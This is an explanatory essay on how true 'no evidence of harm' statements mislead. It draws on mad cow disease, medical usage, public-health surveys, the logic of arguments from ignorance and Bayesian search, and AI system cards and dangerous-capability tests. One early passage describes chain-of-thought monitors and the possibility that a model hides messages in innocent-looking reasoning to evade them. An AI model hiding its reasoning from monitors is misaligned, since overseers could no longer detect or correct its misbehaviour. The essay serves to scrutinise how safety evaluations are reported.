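# "No evidence of harm": how a true statement about risk can mislead, from mad cow disease to AI testing

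## What "no evidence of harm" can mean

A no-evidence statement is a claim such as "there is no evidence that X is harmful" or, from a company that has tested its own product, "we found no dangerous capability". Health officials have made such statements for decades about food, vaccines, implants and radio masts, and AI companies now make them about their models. The statement can be true and still mislead people, because most of those who hear it assume that somebody looked for the harm in a way that would have found it.

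In January 1994 Kenneth Calman, the British government's Chief Medical Officer, responded to newspaper stories linking beef to Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), a rare and fatal human brain disease. The suspected cause was bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle. He said that, on the basis of the work done so far, "there is no evidence whatever that ...", and complained that the stories frightened people "for no good reason". UK Parliament's *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease*, a written answer in the official record, reproduces his statement. In March 1996 the government told Parliament that BSE had passed to humans.

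The AI example is from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI runs monitors that read this "chain of thought" (CoT) for signs of misbehaviour. A model that could hide messages in innocent-looking reasoning would get past them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report released with the model, states: "We have not seen evidence of steganographic CoT reasoning". ("Steganographic" means hidden inside ordinary text.) OpenAI then inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Six days later, it added a caution to a different part of the report, on tests of whether the model behaves as intended: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

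Calman and OpenAI both reported a null result, meaning that people searched for something and did not find it. "Search" here means anything people do to look for a harm, such as disease surveillance, a laboratory study, or a test of a model.

### Four situations behind the same words

Sometimes "no evidence of harm" means that nobody has looked for it. In *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (2013), R. Scott Braithwaite, a physician at New York University, made up these examples for his fellow doctors: there is no evidence to suggest that ambulances save more patients with acute internal bleeding than taxis do, and none that looking both ways before crossing a street reduces pedestrian deaths. He pointed out that both statements are technically correct if "evidence" means a formal test in a large enough study, because nobody has run one.

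In other cases somebody has looked, but with a search too weak to find much. The sensitivity of a search is the probability that it would find the danger if the danger were there. When sensitivity is low, a null result is likely whether or not the danger exists. In December 2021 the *Financial Times* ran a "no evidence" story on whether the Omicron variant of the coronavirus was milder than its predecessor. The blogger Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post* that one study had failed to reject the null hypothesis, the statistician's starting assumption that there is no difference. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus lowered their probability that Omicron was less lethal from 72% to 63% when the study came out, but soon raised it to 80%. The missing evidence in this case was for good news, but the same reasoning applies to evidence of harm.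 Calman's search was also weak, because diseases of this family can take decades to produce symptoms and the unit that tracked CJD cases for him dated only from 1990.

A finding of "no evidence" means more when the search was strong. In 1987 Brown and colleagues concluded a 15-year study of CJD in France and a review of the world literature, and found no evidence that people catch scrapie, a disease of sheep that resembles BSE. Louise Cummings (2015), in *The Use of "No Evidence" Statements in Public Health*, argues that they were entitled to conclude that people do not catch it, and she calls the absence of evidence proof. "Proof" is a strong word for an epidemiological finding, but a link had had many years to appear, and people who knew what to look for had been watching.

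The fourth possibility is that evidence exists but the speaker has judged it too poor to count. Alexander's example was alien abduction. Hundreds of people say that aliens have taken them, and if a hundred people said that Bob had stabbed them, no court would say that the prosecution had "no evidence". People who say there is "no evidence" of alien abduction mean that there is none fit for a scientific journal. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to the comparison because everyone knows that stabbings happen, and they leave wounds and hospital records, whereas nobody has established that aliens visit the earth. That is a good reason to give the witnesses' testimony very little weight, but it is still evidence.

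### Two complaints about the phrase

Alexander's main complaint, in a December 2021 post, was that science journalists use "no evidence" both for claims that nobody has checked, some of them very likely true, and for claims that researchers have firmly disproved. *The Trouble With 'No Evidence'* (CAV, 2021) quotes the passage in which he takes the side of an ordinary newspaper reader during the pandemic. The reader learns that there is "no evidence of human-to-human transmission of coronavirus", and a month later it turns out to be common. The same thing happens with indoor dining, and then with a new strain that is supposedly no more transmissible. Then the reader learns that there is "no evidence" that 45,000 people died of complications from vaccines. This time the journalists mean that the claim is false, but the reader has already seen them use the same phrase about claims that turned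 out to be true.

Some of Alexander's readers defended the phrase. One argued on Astral Codex Ten that for a short time in January 2020 there really was no evidence that the virus passed between people, and that if the public misunderstands an accurate phrase, the public needs educating. But education would not help much here, because a reader who knows that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence still cannot tell from the headline whether anyone has looked for it.

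Braithwaite had made a similar complaint about medicine eight years earlier, in the journal *JAMA*. His six dangerous words were "there is no evidence to suggest", which he found 3,055 times in MEDLINE, the main database of medical papers. He called the phrase "ambiguous while seeming precise" and compared it with the grades that the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, gives to medical interventions. A doctor who uses the phrase may mean that studies have shown a treatment to have no benefit (grade D), that the science is inconclusive or insufficient (grade I), or that the decision is a close call that depends on the patient (grade C). If a doctor means "insufficient" and somebody hears "no benefit", a patient can miss out on a useful treatment. Braithwaite wanted doctors to say which of these they meant instead and, where the science was inconclusive, to add what their own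 experience suggested.

His count shows that the words are common, but he relied on his experience of colleagues for the claim that they mislead. *"No evidence" as a Valley of Bad Rationality* gives an example that fits what he described, in which a cancer doctor told a patient's relative that there was no evidence that more chemotherapy would help. The relative asked whether this meant that many studies had found no benefit or that there were too few studies to tell, and the doctor did not understand the difference. This is one side's account of one conversation, but if it is right, the people who use the phrase can be confused by it as well as the people who hear it.

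### What the qualifiers do

Officials seldom use the phrase "no evidence of harm" on its own. Cummings collected nine statements by the World Health Organization and health authorities in Britain, Ireland, Australia and Canada, and nearly all contain an extra word or clause. She argues that speakers use each of these additions to indicate what sort of evidence the claim is about.

In May 1999 Britain's Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, and Sir Robert May reported that there was "no current evidence" that the process of genetically modifying food is inherently harmful. "Current" limits the claim to the evidence available at the time and leaves open that more could turn up later. The words "process" and "inherently" also narrow the claim, though much less obviously. Someone could accept the whole sentence and still think that a particular modified crop was dangerous.

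The word "scientific" restricts the statement to one kind of evidence. In 2010 Ontario's Chief Medical Officer of Health wrote that there was no scientific evidence that low-frequency sound from wind turbines causes adverse health effects. A neighbour's report of headaches that began when the turbines did is evidence of a sort, but the statement doesn't cover it. Scientists and non-scientists can also understand the phrase differently. According to *What we've got here is a failure to communicate scientific evidence* (Sotala, 2013), a scientist who tells an enthusiast that there is "no scientific evidence" for a new diet means roughly that the diet might work but its successes could be coincidence. The enthusiast can easily take this to mean that the diet doesn't work.

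Adding the word "convincing" sets an even higher standard for evidence. The World Health Organization stated in 2006 that there was "no convincing scientific evidence" of harm from the weak radio signals of phone masts and wireless networks. Such a statement can be true even if there is some evidence of harm, as long as that evidence isn't convincing.

"Not the slightest", by contrast, adds emphasis. Calman used it in 1994 about eating beef, in the same sentence as "no evidence whatever", and Cummings takes such expressions to stress that the search was especially thorough. Calman did describe some of the research supporting his statement, which covered how common CJD was, the cause of each case and possible links with BSE. The emphasis adds nothing to that description. Doctors could not examine cases that had yet to appear, however thoroughly they examined those of 1994.

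Qualifiers also get lost when a statement is repeated. In January 2012 Sir Bruce Keogh, the medical director of Britain's National Health Service, presented an expert group's report on PIP breast implants. "On the available data", the group found no evidence that these implants carried a higher risk of breast cancer than other silicone gel implants. In May Ireland's Chief Medical Officer said in a statement, "There is no evidence of increased risk of cancer for women with this implant." This version leaves out the available data and the comparison with other implants, and changes "breast cancer" to "cancer". The comparison matters because the British sentence would be true even if all silicone implants raised the risk equally. The Irish authorities may have had further grounds for the broader claim, but a woman who read both statements had no way to know.

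### Lying and misleading

Lying, as most people understand it, means saying something you believe is false in order to make others believe it. Misleading means bringing others to a false or unsupported belief, which a true statement can do. If an official has withheld a sound study showing harm and announces that there is no evidence of harm, the official is lying. If the official knows that nobody has done a study, the same announcement is true, but the public may come away just as misinformed.

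Cummings writes that the early assurances about BSE were factually correct but raised the "misleading implication" that BSE could not pass to people. She calls such statements "safe" for speakers because they say nothing false and so don't risk their scientific standing or, in most cases, a lawsuit. She also thinks officials issued the assurances knowing what the public would conclude. Her support for this is indirect. Officials only occasionally added the facts, such as the long incubation period, that would have stopped people from drawing that conclusion. She does not make the same charge against expert groups like the one on wind turbines, which had time to deliberate and no panic to calm. Speakers can also mislead unintentionally, if they honestly mistake a weak search for a strong one and pass the mistake on.

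### How AI developers test for danger

In AI, the search is usually a dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists three areas of concern: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, or the ability to speed up AI research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers similar areas and adds nuclear and radiological dangers and harmful manipulation of people.

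Many of these tests are sets of questions or tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a table comparing what developers do, lists several for biology. These include WMDP, a multiple-choice exam in hazardous knowledge, and BioLP-bench, in which the model has to find mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, the table includes CyberGym, in which the model tries to reproduce known flaws in real software.

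An exam score does not settle whether a model is dangerous, so developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a model back. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical", and GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and reserves them for the threats that need its strictest precautions.

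The results go into a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks that the developer publishes with the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes one with every release. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, 2026) covers the model's skill at software and office work, its honesty and its capacity for sabotage, as well as the dangerous capability evaluations that the company's policy requires. Google calls its counterpart a "model card". Developers vary in how much they disclose about their tests. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, several entries read "Not Mentioned", which could mean that nobody looked or only that nobody reported it.

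Developers also word null results differently, even from one of their own reports to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models and states, "None of them reach our High threshold in AI Self-Improvement." The statement is worded as a claim about what the models can do, but the company's evidence is test results, which support the claim only if the testers got the models to do their best. That takes elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts to draw out a model's full ability.

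OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a product that can operate a web browser, is more guarded. The company wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could give meaningful help towards biological harm, but it still applied the safeguards for High capability. In a 2026 announcement about cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". The wording matters most when the tests are poor. A developer that asks whether it can rule out a danger will respond to a weak test with more caution than one that asks whether it has found the danger.

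## How a true report of finding nothing persuades people that there is no danger

When someone reports finding no evidence of harm, people conclude, often for good reasons, that there is no harm, even though the speaker did not claim this. Suppose a driver takes a car to a garage because the brakes feel soft, and the mechanic says, "I found nothing wrong with the brakes." The driver goes home reassured, but will feel deceived on learning that the mechanic only looked at the tyres, even though the statement was true and the mechanic never claimed to have examined the brakes.

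The philosopher Paul Grice used the word "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. Hearers work it out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. Grice thought that people in conversation expect one another to give as much information as the hearer needs (the maxim of quantity) and to stick to the subject (the maxim of relevance). People also expect speakers to have grounds for what they say.

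With these expectations, a listener could have reasoned as follows from Calman's statement in 1994 that there was "no evidence whatever" that BSE causes CJD:

1. Calman is the Chief Medical Officer, so he knows what research there is.
2. People want to know whether beef is dangerous. A lack of evidence has no bearing on that unless somebody has looked, so he would not mention it unless somebody had.
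3. If he knew that the search was too weak or too early to find anything, he would tell us, because we would need to know. He hasn't, so the search must have been good enough to find a real danger.
4. The search found nothing, so beef is safe.

Few people would go through these steps consciously, and Cummings describes the inference as "almost automatic". But the steps show that the inference is reliable only if the search was good enough, and Calman did not say that it was.

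The maxim of quantity can also lead to the opposite conclusion. "Beef is safe" is a stronger and more useful claim than "there is no evidence that beef is harmful", so a suspicious listener might infer that an official who chose the weaker claim could not vouch for the stronger one. Many listeners probably don't draw this inference, because they expect scientists to speak guardedly. Ordinary usage also encourages the reassuring reading. When people say "I don't think it will rain", they mean that they think it will stay dry. The philosopher George Schedler, whom Cummings quotes, observed in 1980 that readers similarly take "there is no reason to believe P" to imply that there is reason to believe P is false.

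A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding to the statement. The mechanic could have said, "I found nothing wrong with the brakes, but I haven't had the wheels off." Calman came close to doing this in October 1995, when he said that there was "currently" no scientific evidence of a link between eating meat and CJD, and that it was important to continue surveillance for some years because of the long incubation period. Cummings gives this as a rare example of an official supplying the missing information. But in the same statement Calman also said that beef was safe to eat, which was the conclusion he had just given listeners a reason not to draw.

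### "If that were true, I would have heard"

People make much the same inference when nobody has told them anything. Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University, described an example in a column for the Illinois Times. He told a friend that extreme global poverty had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, saying he would have heard about it by now.

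Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut", and he thinks it is often sound. Anyone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can safely assume it is still standing. The shortcut works when the facts are easy to observe, competent reporters publish their findings, and the reports would reach the person relying on them. It fails for subjects that a person's usual news sources may never cover, such as conditions in a local prison. People who use the shortcut there keep whatever beliefs they already had.

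*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's five conditions for a belief of this kind to be reliable. A source must cover the subject (source existence) and do so reliably (reliable coverage). Enough time must have passed for the source to discover and report the fact (sufficient interval). The person must have heard no such report (silence) and must be someone whom a report would have reached (receptivity).

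When an official says there is no evidence of harm, most of these conditions seem to be met. In 1994 a member of the public could reasonably suppose that specialists were watching for unusual cases of CJD and would report any they found, and that the Chief Medical Officer would hear about them and tell the public. But one condition, that enough time had passed, was not met. BSE had appeared in British cattle only in 1986, and the incubation period was so long that even a perfect surveillance system might have had nothing to report yet.

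When all the conditions hold, silence can be very good evidence. Pedersen and Kallestrup consider a source that, in nearly all cases, provides evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true. They show that when such a source provides no evidence good enough to justify believing a claim, that absence justifies disbelieving it. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong about some sources. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, used the slogan against critics of the Iraq war when nobody had found weapons of mass destruction there, and Pedersen and Kallestrup are inclined to think he was not entitled to use it.

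### The argument from ignorance

Logicians call the last step of this reasoning an argument from ignorance. Its simplest form is "nobody knows that P is true, therefore P is false", but people also use it to conclude that P is true because nobody knows that it is false. Textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy, and bad examples are easy to find. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, give "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." But they also give "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects", and medicine often relies on this kind of reasoning.

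Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, explains the difference by a premise that people usually leave out. Written in full, the argument is:

1. There is no reliable evidence available to us that P is true.
2. If P were true, it would be reasonable to expect such evidence to be available to us.
3. Therefore, P is not true.

The conclusion is provisional, since new evidence could overturn it. A critic can ask whether there really is no reliable evidence, and whether we should have expected any. Hinton thinks the dispute will usually be about the second question. He discusses an example from the philosopher A.J. Kreider, who holds that when there is no evidence of a tiger in the room, the best explanation is that there is no tiger. Hinton agrees, but adds that this is the best explanation only because people would expect to notice a tiger. Seeing no sign of a virus tells them almost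 nothing, because they would not expect to notice one.

Hearers supply Hinton's missing premise when they work out what a speaker implies by saying there is no evidence of harm. An official who says "there is no evidence that beef is harmful" has stated only the first premise. The hearer assumes that the official would not have said so unless the second were also true.

Hinton also separates what people should believe from what they should do. Douglas Walton, who wrote about these arguments for more than thirty years, counted as one of them the rule that if you don't know a gun is unloaded, you should assume it is loaded. Hinton replies that this rule is a precaution. In his view, not knowing gives you a reason to handle the gun as if it were loaded, but no reason to think it is. Similarly, an official can think a food is probably safe and still restrict it, because people would die if the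 official were wrong.

### Closure and exhaustive search

Cummings gives two conditions for an argument from ignorance to be reasonable. Closure means the relevant knowledge is complete enough for a real danger to show up in it. Exhaustive search means somebody has examined all of that knowledge. Walton's example of a railway timetable shows how they differ. If the timetable does not list Hatfield among the stops of the 13:00 from London to Newcastle, a passenger can conclude that the train does not stop there. That would be a mistake if the timetable were an unfinished draft (no closure), or if the passenger had read only half the column (no exhaustive search).

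According to Cummings, the argument that people do not catch scrapie from sheep met both conditions, closure and exhaustive search. It had closure because scrapie had been present in British sheep for about 250 years when BSE appeared, and British scientists had studied it since the 1940s. The review by Brown and colleagues supplied the exhaustive search. A committee assessing BSE in the late 1980s could not have achieved closure, however much it read.

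Closure comes in degrees. Hahn and colleagues imagine asking the organiser of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming and being told, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming." This means nothing if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but the more people have replied, the more confident one can be that Smith is coming, and if everybody has replied, it means that he is.

Researchers disagree about how often closure is complete. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (2004), Oaksford and Hahn thought that people can rarely assume it in the real world. Hinton replies that it is common. For instance, a teacher can safely treat anyone missing from a signed attendance list as absent. He adds that reasoning from a complete list isn't an argument from ignorance, since someone who reads a full list of World Cup winners and doesn't find Poland on it knows that Poland hasn't won.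 He is right about such lists, but nobody has a complete list of the effects of a new disease or technology, so Oaksford and Hahn's view is closer to the truth for the risks that officials make no-evidence statements about.

Scientists still have to use arguments from ignorance when they don't have all the relevant evidence. Early in the BSE epidemic, researchers at Britain's Central Veterinary Laboratory had to choose which species to test for susceptibility to BSE. The experiments were expensive and could take years. The researchers included sheep, mink and hamsters, which scientists had already infected with scrapie. They left out cats and exotic hoofed animals such as the gemsbok, an African antelope, because there was no evidence that scrapie had ever spread to them. Both later caught BSE. Cummings defends the choice as a sensible way to spend limited money when little was known, and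 it probably was. But the researchers could not tell from scrapie which species were safe from BSE, because BSE could infect species that scrapie was not known to infect.

### Cummings's questionnaire

Cummings wanted to know whether members of the public take account of closure and search when they judge a no-evidence statement. She gave a questionnaire to 879 adults aged 18 to 65, most of whom she recruited in hospitals, the staff canteens of large shops and private health clubs. 293 people completed each of the three versions, so different people judged different scenarios. *Informal Fallacies as Cognitive Heuristics in Public Health Reasoning* (Cummings, 2014) describes the method and gives the full results.

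Eight of the scenarios tested arguments from ignorance. Each was a paragraph about a health question that ended with a no-evidence statement. One described a new asthma drug tested in trials on several thousand people in North America, Britain and Europe. An independent committee of experts considered all the results and concluded that there was no evidence that the drug was unsafe. People then had to say whether the drug was safe, choosing "yes", "no" or "don't know", and explain their answer. Two easy questions about the facts in the paragraph made the exercise look like a reading test.

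Cummings varied whether the scenario described closure and whether it described an exhaustive search. She used one real and one invented case for each combination, because people may already have opinions about real controversies. The percentages are the shares of people who accepted the conclusion that the no-evidence statement suggested, usually that something was safe.

| What the scenario described | Invented case | Accepted | Real case | Accepted |
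|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure and exhaustive search | New asthma drug | 68.4% | Scrapie and humans | 71.4% |
| Closure, but limited search | Food additive in dairy products | 33% | Genetically modified food | 17.6% |
| Exhaustive search, but incomplete closure | Source of a food poisoning outbreak | 16.6% | Swine flu vaccine | 25.3% |
| Incomplete closure and limited search | Chemicals in a drug factory's waste water | 10.3% | BSE and humans | 20% |

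In both sets, most people accepted the conclusion when both conditions held, and at most a third did when either was missing. The invented cases also fall into the order Cummings emphasises, but the real ones do not. Slightly more people accepted the conclusion about BSE, where both conditions failed, than the one about genetically modified food, where only the search was poor. With 293 people answering each question, a gap that small could easily be chance. Existing opinions probably mattered too. In the BSE case, 27.6% neither accepted the conclusion nor chose "don't know", far more than in any other scenario, presumably because they remembered that BSE did infect people.

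In the other scenarios, most of those who did not accept the conclusion answered "don't know". For the factory chemicals, 88% of all respondents gave that answer. They thought the statement gave them no basis for deciding whether the chemicals were dangerous. Many of their explanations were good. A 50-year-old man who had left education after secondary school compared BSE with asbestosis, a lung disease that can appear 30 years after exposure to asbestos. He asked how anyone could know the incubation period of a human version of BSE when BSE itself had only emerged in 1986. Several people rejected the claim about the food additive because the scientist who made it on television had not read most of the research.

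Cummings attributes the sharp fall in acceptance partly to double negatives. People have to cancel two negatives to get from "no evidence that the vaccine is unsafe" to "the vaccine is safe", and laboratory studies show that this makes them less likely to draw a valid conclusion. But the asthma scenario contained the same double negative, and two thirds of people had no trouble with it. A simpler explanation is that the argument needs both conditions, so forty years of studies of a food additive do little to reassure people if the person vouching for it has not read them.

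Each combination of conditions had only one real and one invented case, so the differences between combinations could partly reflect the topic or the wording. Cummings's percentages are more informative than her significance tests, in which she mistakenly compares chi-square values as large as 58 with 0.05, the usual cut-off for p-values.

Her figures also suggest that people with less education were more likely to accept these conclusions, a difference she plays down. She reports no significant effect of education in the data she tested, but 44% of people with only a secondary education accepted the conclusion about the food additive, compared with 27.2% of those who had been to university. In the food poisoning case, the figures were 27% and 11.7%. Two thirds of her respondents had a university education, a much larger share than in the British population, so the public as a whole may be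 less wary than her totals suggest.

The same questionnaire tested how far people trust experts, since the hearer's reasoning starts from the assumption that the speaker knows the subject. In one real case, aspirin manufacturers helped set up a panel of leading scientists and paid each member a fee. The panel concluded that there was "insufficient evidence" that aspirin caused Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness in children. Only 4.2% of respondents rated this conclusion valid and 33.8% moderately valid, while 62% rated it not valid. When the experts in a real case were well qualified and independent, 93.7% rated their conclusions valid or moderately valid. So people also discount a reassuring finding when they learn who paid for it.

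These findings seem to conflict with Cummings's other claim, that officials could count on a "guileless public" to hear "no evidence of harm" and conclude "no harm". Her respondents were not guileless, but she had told them how long scientists had studied the question, how many people had taken part in the trials and whether the speaker had read the research. People who hear a no-evidence statement on the news usually get none of this information. The study shows that people discount the statement when they know that the search was poor, but it does not show what they conclude from the phrase alone. Testing that would require giving some people only the phrase and others the phrase with a description of the search, then comparing their answers. For BSE there is only indirect evidence, such as the public dismay in March 1996, which Cummings takes as a sign that many people had believed there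 was no risk.

### One test or fifty

Psychologists have also measured how much the amount of evidence matters. Oaksford and Hahn treated the argument from ignorance as a matter of probability, in which failing to find something should lower one's confidence that it exists by an amount that depends on the test. On this view, the textbook fallacies have nothing wrong with their form but are weak, like any argument from very little evidence.

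In their 2004 experiment, they asked people to judge short dialogues in which one character tried to convince another, for example about whether a drug had side effects. They varied whether the argument rested on one test or fifty, whether it was positive (a test found an effect) or negative (no test found one), and how strongly the listener already believed the conclusion. According to Hahn and colleagues' summary, people found fifty tests more convincing than one, positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, and any argument more convincing when the listener already leaned towards its conclusion.

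That experiment covered only two topics, and the difference between one test and fifty was obvious. Hahn and colleagues therefore ran another with 73 students and staff at Cardiff University, using four new topics and varying the source of the evidence instead of the amount. In one dialogue, about privatising public transport, the evidence came either from a non-governmental research body or from television interviews with passers-by. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated arguments from the better sources 5.58 on average and the others 3.21. How strongly the listener believed the conclusion beforehand made a difference of only 0.15.

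They tested closure in a further experiment with 72 undergraduates, who judged what they could conclude from what a library catalogue, a train timetable, a newspaper archive or a patient's medical notes did or did not mention. Positive evidence was always more convincing than silence, but how convincing silence was depended on the source. Students were fairly willing to conclude that a book was on the shelf when a catalogue did not list it as missing (6.16 out of 10), but less willing to conclude that it was missing when the catalogue did not list it as on the shelf (4.0).

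These experiments fit Cummings's finding that people take into account what they know about a search. They also suggest that a speaker could make a no-evidence statement more persuasive by citing more studies, without making it better supported. "Fifty studies have found no evidence of harm" sounds much stronger than "one study has found no evidence of harm", and it is stronger if the studies could have found the harm. But if a disease takes ten years to appear and each study followed people for only one year, more studies of that length won't find it.

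## How to work out what a failed search shows

Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 new products are dangerous, and a regulator puts all 1,000 through a test that finds 90% of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. The test catches 180 products and passes the other 820, of which 20 are dangerous. A product that passes therefore has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous, down from 20% before the test. If the test finds only 10% of the dangerous products, it passes 980, including 180 dangerous ones, and the chance falls only to 18.4%. If the test cannot find any dangerous products, all 1,000 pass and the chance stays at 20%.

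Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the same answers. Let p be the probability of danger before the search (the "prior") and s the sensitivity of the search. If there are no false alarms, then:

probability of danger after a null result = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the chance that the danger exists and the search misses it. The denominator adds the chance that there is no danger. If the search raises false alarms at a rate f, (1 − p) becomes (1 − p)(1 − f), because some safe products fail the test.

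The rule is simpler in odds. If a test gives no false alarms, a null result multiplies the odds of danger by 1 − s, where s is the test's sensitivity. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4, and a null result from a test with 90% sensitivity cuts them to 1 to 40. A worried parent and a confident official may start from very different priors, but if they agree on the sensitivity, they should multiply their odds by the same factor.

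If a search had any chance of finding a danger, finding nothing must lower the probability of that danger at least slightly. The test with 10% sensitivity has a 2% chance of finding danger in a given product, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 98% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 18.4%. Weighted by their chances, these two results average 20%, the probability before the test. If finding nothing left the probability at 20%, the average would be above 20%, and people should already be more worried before running the test.

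### How far the slogan is true

So absence of evidence is evidence of absence, though often very weak evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober thought this explained why the opposite slogan survives. When a search was unlikely to find anything, its failure makes so little difference that saying it makes none seems harmless. Brewer summarises Sober's view in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence* and traces the slogan to a quarrel among geologists in the 1890s. Henry Howorth had suggested that some of England's stray boulders were brought by Danish pirates, who used them as anchors, rather than by glaciers. He asked where the moraine was, the heap of debris that a glacier leaves at its front. Thomas Sheppard replied in 1895 that there could have been an ice sheet even without a moraine, and quoted the slogan, crediting it to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

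Two years later, Bell himself used missing evidence to argue that the sea had never covered the land. He said it would have left traces all over the country, and geologists had found hardly any. This is consistent with the slogan if a sea would very likely leave traces, while a glacier could easily leave no visible moraine.

Brown and Key (2019) point out in *You look but do not find* that after repeated searches for Vulcan, a planet that was supposed to be disturbing Mercury's orbit, astronomers could conclude that it did not exist. Brown and Key also argue, less convincingly, that fish do not feel pain, because nobody has found in fish the brain circuits that pain requires in other vertebrates. A search for those circuits is a sensitive test for pain only if fish could not feel pain in some other way, and critics of the argument think that fish might.

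Brewer thinks that missing evidence can matter even when there was little reason to expect it. Blueschist, a rock that forms when one plate of the earth's crust slides under another, is absent from rocks more than about a billion years old. The geologist Robert Stern takes this as evidence that plates were not moving in this way for at least part of the time before that. Others reply that older blueschist may have eroded, or that a hotter earth may have destroyed it. Brewer defends Stern's inference because it prompts geologists to investigate how such rocks form and survive. That is a good reason to pursue the idea, but it does not make it more probable. Stern also argues that older blueschist would have survived, and so that the search was sensitive enough to find it.

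### The search for Air France 447

A search may be able to detect a danger in one place but not in another. The same is true of a search for a wreck, and analysts did the calculation in full for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard. For almost six days, aircraft and ships found no debris. Ships then listened for 31 days for the locator beacons on the flight recorders and heard nothing. Two sonar searches of the ocean floor also failed, the second of which concentrated on a rectangle that experts had described as a 95% confidence zone.

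In July 2010 the French investigators asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck was likely to be, given the searches that had already failed. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method. The analysts represented the possible locations by 75,000 points, all within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. For each failed search, they estimated the probability that it would have found the wreck if the wreck had been at a given point, and multiplied that point's probability by one minus that number. They then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. This removed most of the probability from points that a good search had covered and raised it at points that nobody had searched. The investigators used the resulting map to plan a new search in 2011, which found the wreck in a week.

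The beacons were the difficult part, and *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) concedes that the team should have handled them differently. The ships would very probably have heard working beacons, so the silence was strong evidence that the wreck was somewhere else, unless the beacons had failed, in which case it was no evidence at all. The team gave the investigators one map for each case, but a single map that allowed for both would have been better.

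Suppose, using invented numbers, that ships passing nearby had a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon, but there was a 50% chance that the beacons had failed. The search's sensitivity would then be only 45%. The same adjustment applies to a blood test that may not react to a new disease. People can seldom look up sensitivity, and Stone and colleagues often had to rely on judgement to estimate it.

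### The rule of three

For many harms, people need to know how common they are as well as whether they exist. In 1983 James Hanley, a Canadian statistician, and Abby Lippman-Hand published a rule for working out how common a harm could be when nobody has seen a case. Under this "rule of three", if a harm has not occurred in n trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is no higher than about 3/n.

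The derivation takes a few lines. If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that one trial is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which its chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The approximation is poor for very short runs. For 10 trials it gives 30%, while the exact equation gives 26%.

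| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Harms in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column multiplies the rate by the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same to estimate how many failures to expect from a deployed AI model. Three hundred tests without a failure are compatible with 10,000 failures in a million uses.

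The same equation shows that a search's sensitivity depends on how common the harm is. The chance that n trials reveal a harm with rate p is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so 300 trials have a 95% chance of revealing a harm that occurs once in 100 uses, a 26% chance if it occurs once in 1,000, and a 3% chance if it occurs once in 10,000.

Some surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications when Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to this kind of surgery in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They collected well-known series of appendix and gall bladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. One report had called keyhole surgery the "method of choice" for removing an appendix. Eypasch and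 colleagues thought such statements were premature or even irresponsible if based on a single series.

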